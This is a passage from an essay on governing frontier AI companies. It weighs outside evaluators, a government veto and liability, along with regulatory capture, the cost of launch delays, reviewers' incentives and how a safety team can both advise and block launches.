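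Evaluators with an employee's access could support an internal safety team's objections, because executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that outsiders shared. Giving a government agency a veto would take the final decision away from the company, but it could strengthen the team indirectly. Security chiefs already get their way by pointing to compliance requirements, and a safety officer could tell executives that the agency would refuse to approve a launch. But executives might start to treat the agency's approval as the only test, and preparing the application would then become the team's main job.

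Liability would give the safety team another argument. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. A written objection from the safety team could then become evidence that costs the company money in court. That might lead executives to take objections more seriously, or to discourage people from writing them down.

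David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that compliance costs are largely fixed, so large laboratories could afford them but firms making many small, specialised models could not.

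His point about fixed costs is sound. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and all of it for one that earns $20 million. But how much this matters depends on who has to comply. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could do the same. That would leave a gap, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

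A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad, but it is a reason to examine who would choose the evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's policy proposals in June included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't shop around for the most lenient. A company trying to capture its regulator would have little reason to give up choosing its own evaluator.

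Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against Amodei that the AI industry can't be trusted to police itself. In a companion newsletter, Karpf says that bank regulators are effective only because they can impose serious penalties, which voluntary monitors can't. That is a good objection to relying on evaluators a company invites in, and it supports the part of Amodei's plan that would give a government agency the power to block.

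### What a stronger veto costs

The obvious drawback of a veto is delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei, in his essay, called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial". The safety benefit may be much smaller than the commercial cost. Lifland estimates that the delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. By the same modelling, which he describes as highly uncertain, an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. What a veto stops matters a great deal, because a team that can hold up only the most visible step may impose a large commercial cost for little protection.

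Reviewers may also block launches to protect themselves. Suppose a product has a 99% chance of earning $10 million and a 1% chance of causing $200 million in damage. Launching it is worth $7.9 million on average. But a reviewer who would lose her job after a disaster and get no credit for the profit has a strong incentive to refuse. Stronger protection against being overruled will let more of these refusals stand.

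Some rules reduce this temptation. A company can require the reviewer to give written reasons and say what would change her mind, and can make a refusal expire unless she renews it. Sexton wants government blocks on AI models to have time limits and to be reversible where possible. Someone independent could examine a sample of old refusals to see how many were mistaken. But an expiry date weakens the default that a launch waits, so for the gravest risks it would be safer to make the refusal last until a named person overrides it.

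The person who holds the veto can also become beholden to the business. Sexton warns that auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps. The prospect of promotion is a subtler influence. Banking Dive reports that several chief risk officers, including C.S. Venkatakrishnan of Barclays, have become chief executives, and that more now see a path to the top jobs. This may attract abler people to risk work, but in Landier and colleagues' model, a reviewer who hopes for a career on the business side is a less useful check. A bank could bar its risk officers from moving to the business side for a few years, though fewer good people might then want the job.

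### Helping and refusing in the same team

A team can probably enable the business and still have a protected power to refuse, since several organisations have managed something close to this. A qualified person works with the factory to understand what went wrong with a batch and still decides whether to certify it. Bank E's risk officers discussed deals with the bankers early, and every deal needed their approval. NASA's engineers help design the spacecraft whose launches they may later oppose.

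In each case, the power to refuse comes from a rule that the people asking for approval can't change by themselves. The reviewers can be helpful without weakening that power because people don't consult them only for their help.

The two jobs will still conflict when a reviewer has to judge a product after spending months improving it. A large company can reduce the conflict by giving the jobs to different people, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests. The engineers who helped would have to tell the colleague who signs off on the launch everything they had learned, including what the product group would rather leave out. They would also need protection, because they would work alongside the people whose launch they had put at risk.

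Small companies may have only one safety specialist. That person could help with the design and leave the launch approval to a director or an outside reviewer, who would know less about the product but have less to lose by refusing. The company would have to pay an outside reviewer for enough time to read the test results, and could not treat a late review as approval.
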